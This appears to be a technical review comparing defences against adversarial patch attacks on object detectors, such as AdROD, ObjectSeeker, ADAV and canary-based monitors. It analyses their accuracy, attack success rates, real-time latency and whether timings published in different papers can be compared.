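Accuracy also fell sharply. On clean COCO images, AP50 for Faster R-CNN dropped from 50.47% to 29.89%. Its certified AP50, the minimum guaranteed under any permitted attack, was 1.54%. The best certified result, with YOLOv3, was 4.21%. The true robustness is probably better, since a 20-step attack reduced the smoothed detector's recall by only 1.1%. But the method takes 2,000 passes per image, which would come to 45 seconds for the Faster R-CNN that takes 22.5 ms per pass in ASD's tests.

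### A proof against a better average

Zheng and colleagues compared certified and uncertified defences under T-SEA, a published patch attack. The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP50 for people, in per cent.

| Defence | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.67 | 41.04 |
| SAC | 67.35 | 65.62 |
| DetectorGuard | 70.63 | 70.04 |
| ObjectSeeker | 71.45 | 71.03 |
| NAPGuard | 85.92 | 84.14 |
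| NutNet | 86.12 | 83.57 |

NutNet beats ObjectSeeker by almost 15 points under one patch, with one small extra network and a single detector pass. However, this result comes from a single attack, T-SEA, and the patches did not target the defences. ObjectSeeker's certificate is still valuable because it limits the damage from every patch of the stated size, including patches nobody has invented yet. NutNet has no such guarantee, so a new patch could push its 86.12% much lower.

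AP50 also penalises ObjectSeeker for inaccurate boxes, although ObjectSeeker doesn't guarantee accurate ones. Under attack, its merged box may surround only a person's legs or be much too large. Such a box counts as an error at an IoU of 0.5, although it could be enough to make a vehicle brake.

The proof is still a weak reason to use ObjectSeeker when patches are on people. On COCO, it covers 15.5% of objects against a small patch on the object. ObjectSeeker defends the others without a guarantee, and NutNet is faster and more accurate in this test. The 121 passes are easier to justify against a patch beside the object, such as a poster near a road, where certified recall is several times higher.

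### Generating new detectors for every frame

AdROD, which Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, relies on randomness rather than proof. For each frame it generates K new detectors from random vectors. Even an attacker who knows the whole program can't know the vectors in advance, so they have to optimise a patch against substitute detectors and hope that it transfers to the real ones.

The generator is a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. A standard hypernetwork for the small YOLO would need 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as the detector itself. AdROD instead keeps the detector's trained weights Θ and generates a small correction for each layer it changes:

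Θ′ = Θ + BA

If Θ is a b × a matrix, B is b × 4 and A is 4 × a. For a layer of 256 × 256 weights, the generator produces 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. This reduces the generator to about 10 million parameters. Training took about ten hours on one GPU and used only clean images, so the defence isn't tied to a particular kind of patch. A penalty on similar weights keeps the generated detectors different from one another.

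Different weights alone gave too little protection, so AdROD also scrambles the image. It divides the image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and rearranges the 16 pixels in each. The random vector that generates a detector's weights also sets the pixel order, which is shifted for the green and blue channels. Each detector has learned to detect objects in images scrambled in its own order, but the fine pattern of an adversarial patch breaks up differently for each one.

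Wu and colleagues tested these parts separately against the SysAdv attack on stop signs. They generated ten detectors and kept every box that any of them found.

| Version | ASR (%) | Clean mAP50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended YOLO | 72.8 | 56.2 |
| Scrambling without retraining | 83.4 | 13.2 |
| Different weights only | 61.3 | 54.4 |
| Scrambling with training | 49.8 | 47.6 |
| Both | 19.5 | 42.4 |

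The combination works far better than either part, but accepting every box also lets in many false ones. AdROD-I, the continuous mode, uses disagreement between the detectors to separate real boxes from false ones. A patch rarely fools all the detectors to the same degree, so their scores tend to vary more at the attacked object than at a false box in the background. AdROD-I keeps every box with a confidence of at least 0.5. Below that, it keeps only boxes at the ten locations where the scores vary most. It then merges the result with the boxes that the original detector finds in the unscrambled frame. This raises clean mAP50 to 54.1% and leaves the ASR at 19.5%.

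The next table gives the ASR in per cent on a wider set of attacks, all optimised against the undefended detector.

| Object and attack | Undefended | ObjectSeeker | AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8 | 65.1 | 19.5 |
| Stop sign, FTE | 85.1 | 75.9 | 21.8 |
| Traffic light, small patch | 44.3 | 29.0 | 9.6 |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9 | 51.2 | 20.2 |
| Car, fixed position | 91.3 | 91.3 | 24.7 |
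| Car, free position | 86.8 | 87.3 | 28.8 |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5 | 52.4 | 17.2 |
| Person, square patch | 58.7 | 33.6 | 8.8 |

AdROD-I protects all four kinds of object, whereas training on stop-sign patches did not protect people. ObjectSeeker does little for stop signs and nothing for cars, despite taking 96.6λ in these tests. This is partly because the tests count a poorly placed box as a successful attack.

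With a printed patch on a real stop sign, AdROD-I reduced the average ASR to 2.5% as a vehicle approached from 20 metres. The undefended detector missed the sign in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. AdROD-I was less effective in a separate vehicle security challenge, where a wide-angle camera made the sign appear smaller. It reduced the ASR from 75.9% to 31.0% for one version of the patch and from 71.9% to 21.9% for another.

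### How many generated detectors are enough?

Each generated detector adds 0.169λ to create its weights, 0.041λ to scramble the image and 0.938λ to run the network without NMS, or 1.148λ in all. Merging adds a fixed 1.63λ, which presumably includes the pass of the original detector. The total is

latency = (1.148K + 1.63)λ

For K = 10, this gives 11.48λ + 1.63λ = 13.11λ. On the Jetson AGX Xavier, that is about 196 ms per frame, or 5.1 FPS, close to the 5.4 FPS that Wu and colleagues report.

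| K | Latency (λ) | Estimated latency on the Jetson (ms) | Estimated FPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 59 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 93 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 196 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 24.6 | 368 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 36.1 | 539 | 1.9 |

The attack success rate on YOLO falls as the number of detectors increases, but the gains diminish beyond ten. Going from 10 to 30 nearly triples the latency for little extra protection. Mean average precision on clean images also declines slightly, because each extra detector can add false boxes.

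Ordinary batching might reduce latency for ObjectSeeker, whose copies all go through the same network, but it can't do so for AdROD, whose detectors have different weights. AdROD's detectors do share the large part, Θ, so a program could in principle process all K scrambled images through Θ in one batch and add the small corrections separately. The nearly linear growth in latency suggests that the timed version did not benefit from this, and a Jetson may have little spare capacity for it anyway.

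Faster R-CNN needed far fewer detectors. In frames from the outdoor test, two detectors (K = 2) reduced the ASR from 63.5% to 9.0%. Three gave 9.8% and four gave 9.0%, so adding more had no measurable benefit. Clean mAP50 fell from 25.2% to between 22.2% and 22.3% in all three cases. If the YOLO cost formula also applies to Faster R-CNN, K = 2 takes 3.9λ instead of 13.1λ.

This result comes from one kind of patch on one kind of object, so two detectors may not be enough for other patches or objects. It is still a good reason to try small values of K first. Even 3.9λ is a long time to spend on a frame without an attack, so Wu and colleagues also offer an on-demand mode, AdROD-II, that generates detectors only after an alarm.

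## Strong defence only when an attack is suspected

AdROD-I takes about 13λ for every frame, even if nobody shows the camera a patch for years. If attacks are rare, an on-demand defence can keep the mean latency close to that of the undefended detector, because only its fast monitor runs on every frame:

mean latency = (1 − q) × t_idle + q × t_on

Here t_idle is the latency without an alarm, t_on the latency with the strong defence running, and q the share of frames on which it runs. That share depends on both real and false alarms:

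q = p × r + (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of frames with an attack, r the share of those that raise the alarm, and f the share of clean frames that raise it falsely. With a small p, q is almost equal to f. Suppose a frame takes 16 ms without an alarm and 200 ms with one, and one frame in 10,000 contains a patch. The mean is 16.2 ms if 0.1% of clean frames cause false alarms, but 34.4 ms if 10% do. The rarity of attacks therefore keeps the mean low only if false alarms are rare too.

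Missed attacks similarly weaken the protection. If the strong defence reduces the ASR from 80% to 5%, but the monitor detects only 90% of attacked frames, the overall ASR is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%, and most of the attacks that still succeed are on frames the monitor missed.

### How AdROD-II notices an attack

AdROD-II, the on-demand mode by Wu and colleagues, relies on the fact that a patch seldom works from every distance. In their outdoor trial, the patch had no effect on the undefended detector between 20 and 12 metres. It hid the stop sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, but in only 46% between 4 metres and 1 metre. An attacked sign is therefore likely to be detected at first and then suddenly missed, whereas ordinary objects usually disappear gradually as they recede into the distance or pass behind something.

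The procedure is as follows:

1. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, follows every object the detector finds. It records the centre, width and height of each box and how fast they are changing.
2. If a box vanishes without shrinking beforehand, the program puts the object on a watch list.
3. The filter continues to predict where the missing box should be for three frames. If the detector finds the object again in that time, the program treats the gap as an ordinary error.
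4. If the object is still missing, the program generates a random detector in the same way as AdROD-I and runs it on the frame. It keeps only boxes that match a predicted position.
5. It generates further detectors one after another, up to ten, and stops as soon as it has recovered every object on the list.
6. If it cannot recover any of them for a sustained period, it issues a warning and stops generating detectors.

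Step 4 should also preserve accuracy on clean images, because a false box elsewhere in the image cannot enter the output. Wu and colleagues did not measure this on COCO because its images are not consecutive video frames.

### The price of waiting

In the outdoor trial, the average ASR was 5.8% against AdROD-II and 2.5% against AdROD-I. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the delayed start of AdROD-II's generated detectors. In one recorded run, the patch began to work at frame 126, and the generated detectors started at frame 128, the third frame in which the sign went undetected.

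The ASR was 3.3% when the program waited one frame, 5.8% with three and 7.9% with five, so each additional frame added a little over one percentage point. Extending this trend to no wait gives about 2%, close to the result for AdROD-I. The unprotected frames therefore probably account for the whole difference between the two modes. A one-frame wait gave the lowest ASR of the three, but it starts the generated detectors almost every time the ordinary detector lapses momentarily.

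These averages depend on the camera's frame rate and on the length of the approach, because three missed frames weigh more in a short video. In the vehicle security challenge, the car travelled at 20 km/h and the camera took 10 frames per second, so three frames correspond to 0.3 seconds and about 1.7 metres. AdROD-II had an ASR of 34.5% and 34.4% against the two versions of the patch, compared with 31.0% and 21.9% for AdROD-I. Both modes still cut the undefended detector's failures by more than half.

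On Faster R-CNN, the on-demand mode gained more from additional detectors than the continuous mode, AdROD-I. Its attack success rate fell from 13.7% with at most two generated detectors to 12.2% with three and 7.1% with four, while AdROD-I's stayed between 9.0% and 9.8%. With four, on-demand protection was slightly better than continuous protection. Wu and colleagues suggest that the tracker locates the attacked object more precisely than disagreement between detectors does.

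### Average and worst-case latency

Without an alarm, AdROD-II takes 1.03λ, of which the tracker accounts for 0.03λ. (The reported throughput of 68.7 FPS is slightly higher than the undefended detector's 66.9, so the measurements evidently vary by a few per cent.) After an alarm, each generated detector adds 1.21λ, slightly more than in AdROD-I because each one also runs NMS. If k is the number of detectors the program uses on a frame, then

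latency = (1.21k + 1.03)λ

Wu and colleagues report an average time of 5.08λ per frame under attack, or 13.9 FPS. Solving the formula for k gives about 3.3 detectors per frame. The table uses λ = 15 ms, the value for the Jetson AGX Xavier.

| Generated detectors, k | Latency (λ) | Estimated latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| None (no alarm) | 1.03 | 15 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 34 |
| 3 | 4.66 | 70 |
| 4 | 5.87 | 88 |
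| 5 | 7.08 | 106 |
| 10 | 13.13 | 197 |

At k = 10, AdROD-II takes 13.13λ, slightly more than the 13.11λ of AdROD-I. The on-demand mode lowers the mean latency but not the maximum. A developer who must guarantee an answer for every frame needs an equally fast processor for either mode.

*AdROD* concludes that AdROD-II is fast enough because its average of 13.9 FPS meets a deadline of 100 ms. By the formula, though, any frame that needs five or more detectors misses this deadline. If every generated detector had the same independent chance of finding the sign, an average of 3.3 detectors would imply a chance of about 29%. The first four detectors would then all fail on 0.71⁴, or about 25%, of the frames after an alarm, and those frames would miss the deadline. The real share could be higher or lower, since some frames are harder than others for all the detectors.

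False alarms can take longer to process than real attacks. The program stops early only when it recovers a missing object. If the ordinary detector briefly reports a sign that does not exist and then drops it, there is nothing to recover, so the program runs all ten detectors on each frame until it gives up. If this happened on 1% of frames, the mean latency would rise only from 1.03λ to 1.15λ, but those frames would each take nearly 200 ms. Wu and colleagues do not report how often this happens on ordinary roads. An attacker might also trigger such alarms deliberately.

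### ARES and the guarantee of deadlines

A low mean latency leaves spare processor time that a vehicle could use for other tasks, but those tasks must give up processor time when an alarm comes. Engineers have studied this problem for years in mixed-criticality systems, where tasks of different importance share a processor. *Combining Task-level and System-level Scheduling Modes for Mixed Criticality Systems* (2020) describes the usual solution, which is to have a normal mode and a critical mode. In critical mode, the system drops less important tasks or runs them less often. *Improving Mixed-Criticality System Consistency and Behavior on Multiprocessor Platforms* (2013) explains that the system traditionally changes mode when it detects that the assumptions behind its safety certification no longer hold.

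*ARES* (Park, Baek and Lee, *Journal of Systems Architecture*, November 2025) applies the same idea to attacks on object detectors. The system normally runs a fast detector with little protection and switches to a slow, certifiably robust one when it detects an attack. A transition manager records when the attack occurs and handles the tasks already running at the switch. A formal schedulability test then checks whether every task can meet its deadline, and the system assigns priorities accordingly.

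An example shows why the switch needs separate treatment. Suppose a camera delivers a frame every 100 ms, and one processor handles object detection, brake control and map updates. Detection takes 20 ms per frame with the fast detector and 60 ms with the robust one. Brake control takes 15 ms, and a map update takes 50 ms.

| Situation | Detector (ms) | Brakes (ms) | Map (ms) | Total per 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
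| Normal mode | 20 | 15 | 50 | 85 |
| Robust detector, map as before | 60 | 15 | 50 | 125 |
| Critical mode, map updated every 250 ms | 60 | 15 | 20 | 95 |

Neither mode is overloaded once the map is updated less often. But if the alarm arrives just as a map update begins, and the system lets the update finish, it has 125 ms of work to do in the next 100 ms, so at least one task will be late. Cancelling the update would avoid this but lose its result. A schedulability test has to cover the switch between modes as well as the steady operation of each.

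According to *ARES*, the system raised overall detection throughput to as much as 8.9 times that of the baseline, which presumably runs the robust detector all the time. A speed-up of this kind depends heavily on how long the attacks last. If the robust detector takes R times as long as the fast one and runs on a share q of frames, the speed-up over running it continuously is

R / (1 + q(R − 1))

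With R = 10, this gives 9.2 if the robust detector runs on 1% of frames, 5.3 at 10% and 1.8 at 50%. The figure of 8.9 is a maximum, so a developer should not expect it in a vehicle whose monitor often raises the alarm.

The schedulability results are probably more useful for safety. Park and colleagues generated random sets of tasks and counted how many passed a schedulability test. The share that passed was 40.8% to 62.9% higher with ARES than with the baseline. If these are relative gains and the baseline could schedule 50 of 100 task sets, ARES could schedule 70 to 81. These results cover worst cases, which AdROD-II's average latency cannot.

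However, the system can meet its deadlines and still output the wrong boxes. If the monitor misses the patch, the robust detector never starts, and its certificate has no effect.

### ADAV and the frame from half a second ago

Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, proposes ADAV, which needs no tracker. It compares the detector's output for each frame with the stored output from 0.5 seconds earlier. The detector, a small YOLOv5, produces 25,200 possible boxes per frame before NMS, and ADAV calculates the mean squared difference between the two frames' outputs. This difference averaged 25.5 for pairs of clean frames and 46.9 when a patch had appeared in between.

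If the difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV computes the gradient of that difference with respect to the new frame's pixels to find which pixels contributed most to it. ADAV adds up the gradients in windows of 20 × 20 pixels, paints over the windows with unusually high totals and runs the detector again. It then stores the cleaned output as a reference for later frames.

Mu tested ADAV on a T4 GPU with 100 dashcam videos and attacked copies of them (240,000 frames in all). The latencies below apply when the system processes one frame at a time.

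| Defence | mAP50, clean (%) | mAP50, attacked (%) | Latency, clean (ms) | Latency, attacked (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| LGS | 38 | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| Defensive frame | 43 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| ADAV | 44 | 36 | 18 | 50 |

ADAV recovers 14 of the 24 points lost to the attack and adds 2 ms on clean video. LGS recovers eight points, but it takes 29 ms per frame and loses eight points on clean video. Under attack, ADAV runs the detector, backpropagates to compute the gradient, and runs the detector again, which is consistent with it being about three times slower.

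During an attack, ADAV can process only 20 frames per second, which is too slow for the cameras in this test, which recorded 30. If the system kept every frame, 30 frames would be waiting after three seconds, and a new one would wait 1.5 seconds before being processed. Dropping a third of the frames avoids this backlog.

The monitor also raises more false alarms than the latencies suggest. For large patches, it had a recall of 95%, a precision of 83% and an accuracy of 88%. These figures imply that it raised the alarm on about 19% of frames without a patch, and the results for smaller patches imply the same rate. If 19% of clean frames took 50 ms, the average would be at least 22 ms instead of 18 ms. One possible reason for the difference is that Mu averaged the frame rates of individual frames, which gives slow frames less weight than averaging their latencies.

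Mu argues that false alarms do little harm, since ADAV may find no suspicious windows and leave the image unchanged. The loss of two points on clean video supports this as far as accuracy is concerned, but computing the gradient still takes time. The precision of 83% also applies only to a test in which about half of the frames contained a patch. If one frame in 10,000 did, a 19% false-alarm rate would mean about 2,000 false alarms for every real one.

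An operator could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. Mu chose the threshold by giving clean and attacked video equal weight, which makes sense for a benchmark but probably not for a vehicle that almost never encounters an adversarial patch.

### Canaries and woodpeckers

A monitor can also work with a single image. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the traces that a hidden object leaves in the detector's output. A patch that hides a person rarely pushes the score to zero, so the monitor looks for candidate boxes that scored at least 0.05 but below the confidence threshold (0.25 in YOLOv8). If there are none, it accepts the detector's ordinary result and stops.

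If there are candidates, it pastes a small defensive picture near each one and runs the detector again. Feng and colleagues designed two kinds:

- A canary is a picture of something unlikely in the scene, such as a zebra. They optimised it so that the detector finds it in a clean image but misses it near an adversarial patch. A missing zebra raises the alarm.
- A woodpecker is a pattern optimised to counteract the patch. If a person appears in the output who was not there before, the program raises the alarm.

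The program can also try the canary first and the woodpecker only if the detector finds the canary.

Of 6,071 clean images, 15.5% contained a candidate box, so the other 84.5% needed a single detector pass. Canaries raised false alarms on 4.9% of all clean images, so the remaining 10.6% would go on to the woodpecker in the combined version. That version would average 1 + 0.155 + 0.106, or about 1.26, passes per clean image, with a maximum of three.

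The measured times do not follow this count closely. The table gives milliseconds per image on an RTX 3090, for photographs from the VOC dataset.

| Detector | Canary, clean | Canary, attacked | Both, clean | Both, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 45 | 62 | 54 | 99 |
| YOLOv2 | 61 | 104 | 92 | 117 |
| YOLOv8 | 74 | 78 | 75 | 80 |

On YOLOv2, adding the woodpecker increased the time to process clean images by half, although the number of passes should rise by only about 9%. On YOLOv8, clean and attacked images took almost the same time. Steps outside the detector may account for much of the delay. Feng and colleagues estimate that their method can sustain about ten frames per second. Where that is too slow, they suggest checking only a random sample of frames.

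The combined version had an F1 score of 0.964 over four kinds of attack, where F1 balances precision and recall. The defensive pictures were optimised for each detector against only one of these attacks. In the same tests, ObjectSeeker, used as an attack detector, scored 0.807, took one to five seconds per image and raised false alarms on 28.2% of clean images.

An alarm from a canary does not locate the hidden person. A woodpecker may reveal the person, but Feng and colleagues use the new box only as evidence of an attack. Another defence would have to supply the final boxes, and false alarms could then account for most of the run time. On YOLOv2, ObjectSeeker took about 3.8 seconds for a clean image. The combined monitor raises false alarms on 5.5% of clean images, so running ObjectSeeker after each alarm would increase the mean latency from 92 ms to about 300 ms even with no attacks. The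 woodpecker alone raises false alarms on 1.4% of clean images, which would bring the mean to about 112 ms, but it misses more attacks.

Feng and colleagues expect that more varied training images would reduce these errors. For fixed cameras, they also optimised the defensive pictures on 20 images from each scene, and the tests that followed produced no false alarms. This makes the method more promising for a surveillance camera than for a vehicle, whose surroundings keep changing.

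### Attacks that raise no alarm

AdROD-II can protect only objects that the ordinary detector has already found. If the patch keeps the detector from ever finding a sign, there is no track to break. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider it difficult for an attacker to suppress detection continuously in practice. Their outdoor trial supports this view for a sign that the camera can see from 20 metres. If a person steps out from behind a parked van, however, the detector might have no chance to find them before the patch takes effect.

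As a fallback, they suggest running the generated detectors periodically. A full AdROD-I check every thirtieth frame would raise the mean latency to (29 × 1.03 + 13.11) / 30, or about 1.43λ. At 30 FPS, an object could still stay hidden for up to a second. The check would also need AdROD-I's rule for separating real boxes from false ones, because without a track there is no predicted position to compare them with.

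ADAV has a similar weakness at the start of a video, because it assumes that the first half-second is clean or that another method, such as LGS, has cleaned it. Errors could also persist later. If ADAV fails to remove a patch completely, it stores an output with objects missing. The frame half a second later may lack the same objects, so the two outputs will look consistent. ADAV also compares the whole output at once. The patches in the tests could suppress most of the objects in a scene, but a patch that hides a single sign would change far fewer of the 25,200 boxes and might not reach the threshold.

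Canaries and woodpeckers need no earlier frame, but an attacker could try to suppress the candidate boxes as well. When Feng and colleagues tried this on 40 images, the average patch had to grow from 22% to 105% of the object's area, which they consider too conspicuous to be practical. Their argument is convincing for a printed board, but less so for adversarial clothing, which already covers most of the person.

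The monitors also differ in how soon they can react. ADAV and the defensive pictures check the current frame before releasing its boxes, which delays the output but leaves no frames unprotected if they detect the attack. AdROD-II releases the ordinary detector's boxes while it waits, and these omit the object hidden by the attack. At 30 FPS, three frames last 100 ms, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 1.1 metres. At 5 FPS, they last 0.6 seconds, and the car travels 6.7 metres.

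## Whether published timings can be compared

When under attack, AdROD-II takes 5.08λ per frame on average, where λ is the undefended detector's time per frame. Wu and colleagues measured 5.6λ for SAC, which runs one small segmentation network to clean the image before detection. By these figures, AdROD-II is faster, even though it generates several new detectors per frame. But the supplement to *AntiStyler* gives 78.0 ms for SAC on a Faster R-CNN that takes 43.2 ms undefended, which is only 1.8λ and would make SAC almost three times as fast as AdROD-II. Both SAC measurements may be correct for their own set-up, but a developer who takes the two defences' times from different papers could easily choose the slower one.

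### The same defences in different papers

Wu and colleagues timed four older defences in their original configurations. The table also lists the accuracy on clean COCO images and the attack success rate (ASR) of the SysAdv patch on stop signs.

| Defence | Time (λ) | Clean mAP50 (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 56.2 | 72.8 |
| LGS | 1.1 | 47.2 | 52.1 |
| SAC | 5.6 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
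| JPEG | 6.7 | 53.7 | 75.1 |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 | 55.7 | 65.1 |

They attribute SAC's time to its U-Net and JPEG's to encoding on the CPU. LGS is both the fastest and the most protective of the four here, though it loses nine points on clean images. SAC's extra time achieves nothing against this patch. (It does far better on traffic lights, where it reduced the ASR of a small patch from 44.3% to 5.7%.)

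Other papers give very different times for the same methods. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) reports times for several defences on an image classification dataset. Its own method looks up similar patches in a database of known attacks, then uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures, to check whether the image contains an adversarial patch. The next table compares the paper's times with three other sets, in milliseconds per image. The *AntiStyler* figures are for Faster R-CNN, as are those of Feng and colleagues, who used clean VOC photographs.

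| Defence | Zheng and colleagues | *AntiStyler* | Feng and colleagues | Kazoom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | 832 | 714 | 34 | – |
| SAC | 44 | 78 | 37 | 1,580 |
| NutNet | 71 | 45 | – | – |
| NAPGuard | 459 | 385 | – | – |
| DIFFender | 12,240 | 7,606 | – | 7,980 |
| PAD | about 30,000 | 55,099 | – | – |
| ObjectSeeker | – | – | 3,705 | – |

The published times are fairly close for four of the defences. They differ by a factor of 1.2 for NAPGuard, 1.6 for NutNet and DIFFender, and 1.8 for PAD. But the times for SAC differ by a factor of more than 40, and those for LGS by a factor of 24 in this table, or about 50 if the 1.1λ from *AdROD* means 16 ms, as it would on the Jetson.

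The time taken by JPEG compression varies just as much. It took 6.7λ in *AdROD* and 0.92 seconds in the tests by Kazoom and colleagues, while FD-JPEG added 5.7 ms to a 22.5 ms detector. But the programs do different work. FD-JPEG changes the rounding step of ordinary JPEG, and Zhang and colleagues copied only its core function from the published code, so their version may skip steps such as writing and rereading a compressed file.

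These gaps can change a paper's conclusion. Kazoom and colleagues consider the retrieval method, which takes 1.97 to 2.25 seconds per image, competitive with existing defences. This is reasonable compared with the 1.58 seconds they report for SAC, but the method would be about 45 to 51 times slower than SAC at the 44 ms that Zheng and colleagues measured.

### What could explain the gaps

LGS takes a fifth as long as SAC in *AdROD*, about as long as SAC in the tests by Feng and colleagues, and 19 times as long in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. A faster GPU would not normally reverse their order, because it would speed up both defenses if both ran on it. The programs must therefore differ, or some of them run LGS on the CPU and others on the GPU.

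The programs differ between papers. Zhang and colleagues found no official code for LGS, so they wrote their own from the published description. Zheng and colleagues changed how LGS fills the suspicious regions. Filling a region is simple, so the search for the regions is more likely the slow part of their version. Programming language can matter too. Wu and colleagues left Jedi out of their timings because they could find only a MATLAB version and thought the comparison would be unfair.

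Image size does not explain the LGS gap. LGS is much faster in *AdROD* than in the benchmark, even though Wu and colleagues used 640 × 640 images, which have 2.4 times as many pixels as the benchmark's 416 × 416 images. The choice of photographs can still matter for other methods. On one RTX 3090 with the YOLOR detector, Feng and colleagues measured 152 ms for SAC on clean VOC photographs and 288 ms on clean INRIA photographs, while LGS rose only from 77 to 93 ms. SAC may have slowed more because INRIA photographs are often larger and SAC processes them at closer to full size.

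Some papers time only the cleaning stage, and others time everything up to the final boxes. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 detectors but give a single time per defence, so their figures probably cover only the cleaning stage. The times reported by Feng and colleagues change with the detector, so they evidently include detection. Including NMS makes little difference. In *AdROD*, a generated detector takes 1.000λ with NMS and 0.938λ without it, a difference of about 0.9 ms on the Jetson.

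Published timings can also differ in whether they include copying the image to the GPU. A 640 × 640 colour image stored as 32-bit numbers occupies 4.9 megabytes, which takes about 0.5 ms to copy at 10 gigabytes per second. Leaving this out would hardly affect a total of 45 ms, but it would reduce a total of 2.5 ms by a fifth, to 2 ms.

Warm-up is another source of error. The first few images on a GPU take longer because the software has to load programs and reserve memory, so careful testers discard those timings. Kazoom and colleagues average over a test set of 400 images, so a start-up time of 20 seconds would add 50 ms to each. Warm-up can hardly explain their 0.92 seconds per image for JPEG, since it would have to last six minutes. Spatial smoothing is a very different operation but took almost as long, at 0.97 seconds. Both times therefore probably consist mostly of work the program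 repeats for every image, such as loading files or running the classifier.

A timer can also stop too early. The CPU sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result, so a program that reads the clock right away records only the time taken to hand over the work. The tester has to make the program wait for the GPU to finish before reading the clock. Without this wait, GPU stages such as SAC would look faster than CPU stages.

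Batching, unlike warm-up, lowers the reported time per image. Dividing the time for a batch by the number of images gives a lower figure than the time any single image takes to finish.

The number of masked copies also affects ObjectSeeker's timings. Its developers timed it with 41 detector passes per image, but the default is 121. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, it took 3.6 to 5.0 seconds per image on four of the detectors and about 1.4 seconds on YOLOv8.

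The table shows how much each cause can change a timing, using examples from the defences and detectors described so far.

| Cause | Example | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | PatchBlock on a laptop and on a Jetson Orin Nano | 4.2 |
| Code | Turning network output into boxes in the poultry system, before and after rewriting | 3.5 |
| Batch size | Network in the poultry system, time per frame alone and in batches of 16 | 3.3 |
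| Number of passes | ObjectSeeker with 41 and 121 passes | 3.0 |
| Image size | 416 × 416 and 640 × 640 pixels, if time grows with the number of pixels | 2.4 |
| Choice of photographs | SAC with YOLOR on VOC and INRIA | 1.9 |
| NMS | One generated detector in AdROD, without and with NMS | 1.07 |

No single cause in the table comes close to a factor of 50, but the effects of processor, code and batch size together would multiply to about 49. A gap as large as the one for LGS could therefore arise without a mistake.

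The published details rule out image size as the cause of the LGS gap and confirm that the code differs, but they are not enough to calculate how much of the gap comes from the hardware. Feng and colleagues name their GPU and software versions, and Zhang and colleagues name their GPU. Wu and colleagues report AdROD's throughput on the Jetson but do not name a device for their chart of older defences. Zheng and colleagues list settings that include image size and the origin of the code, but they do not name a processor, and neither do Kazoom and colleagues in their timing analysis.

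### Percentages depend on the detector

A cleaning stage that takes 6 ms adds 27% to the run time of a detector that takes 22.5 ms, but 200% to that of one that takes 3 ms. Small detectors can now run at least that fast on suitable hardware. Developers advertise about 2 ms on a T4 GPU for the smallest versions of RF-DETR and YOLO26, using compiled code and half-precision numbers. Mu measured 16 ms for a small YOLOv5 on the same type of GPU. The networks differ, but differences in software and in which steps were timed probably explain much of the gap. Advertised figures often cover only the network, which took up a small part of the time per frame in the poultry system.

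The next table combines three measured stage times with detectors of different speeds. Each value is total latency divided by λ, assuming the stage takes the same time with every detector.

| Added stage | λ = 22.5 ms | λ = 15 ms | λ = 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD, one cleaned copy (0.8 ms) | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.27 |
| FD-JPEG (5.7 ms) | 1.25 | 1.38 | 2.90 |
| SAC in *AntiStyler* (34.8 ms) | 2.5 | 3.3 | 12.6 |

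Even ASD's single cleaning step would no longer be negligible on a 3 ms detector. The figures may also explain SAC's 5.6λ in *AdROD*. If SAC took the same 34.8 ms there, a detector with a latency of 7.6 ms would give this slowdown. A small YOLO could plausibly run that fast on a desktop GPU, so SAC's running time may be similar in the two papers even though its slowdown relative to the detector differs.

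By contrast, the time taken by defences with many detector passes grows with λ, so their slowdown stays fairly constant while the milliseconds change. In *AdROD*, ObjectSeeker took 96.6λ. With the default of 121 passes, this is about 0.8λ per pass, perhaps because the program processes some copies together. A developer can roughly estimate the time with another detector by multiplying the slowdown by that detector's latency. For a cleaning stage, adding the milliseconds measured on the same type of machine gives a better estimate.

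### λ as a common unit

λ works as a device-independent unit if the whole defence runs on the same processor as the detector and speeds up in proportion to it. For example, if a new GPU halves the time for each of ten detector passes, the total in milliseconds also halves, but the total in λ stays the same.

Expressing running time as a multiple of the detector's own time, λ, doesn't make results comparable across machines when part of the defence runs on the CPU and the detector runs on the GPU. Suppose cleaning takes 10 ms on the CPU and detection takes 20 ms on the GPU, for a total of 30 ms, or 1.5λ. With a GPU four times as fast, detection takes 5 ms and the total falls to 15 ms, which is now 3λ. A faster CPU with the old GPU would lower the multiple instead. Wu and colleagues attribute JPEG's delay to the CPU, so its 6.7λ is difficult to transfer to another machine.

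The published λ values for AdROD itself also disagree slightly with its frame rates on the Jetson. The undefended detector's rate implies a larger λ than the other rates do:

| Mode | Latency (λ) | Throughput (FPS) | Implied λ (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 1.00 | 66.9 | 14.9 |
| AdROD-II, no alarm | 1.03 | 68.7 | 14.1 |
| AdROD-II, under attack | 5.08 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| AdROD-I | 13.11 | 5.4 | 14.1 |

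The three defended modes agree almost perfectly with one another, so random variation probably doesn't explain the mismatches. Perhaps Wu and colleagues calculated these rates from a separate measurement of λ, at about 14.1 ms, which would put the undefended detector at about 71 FPS.

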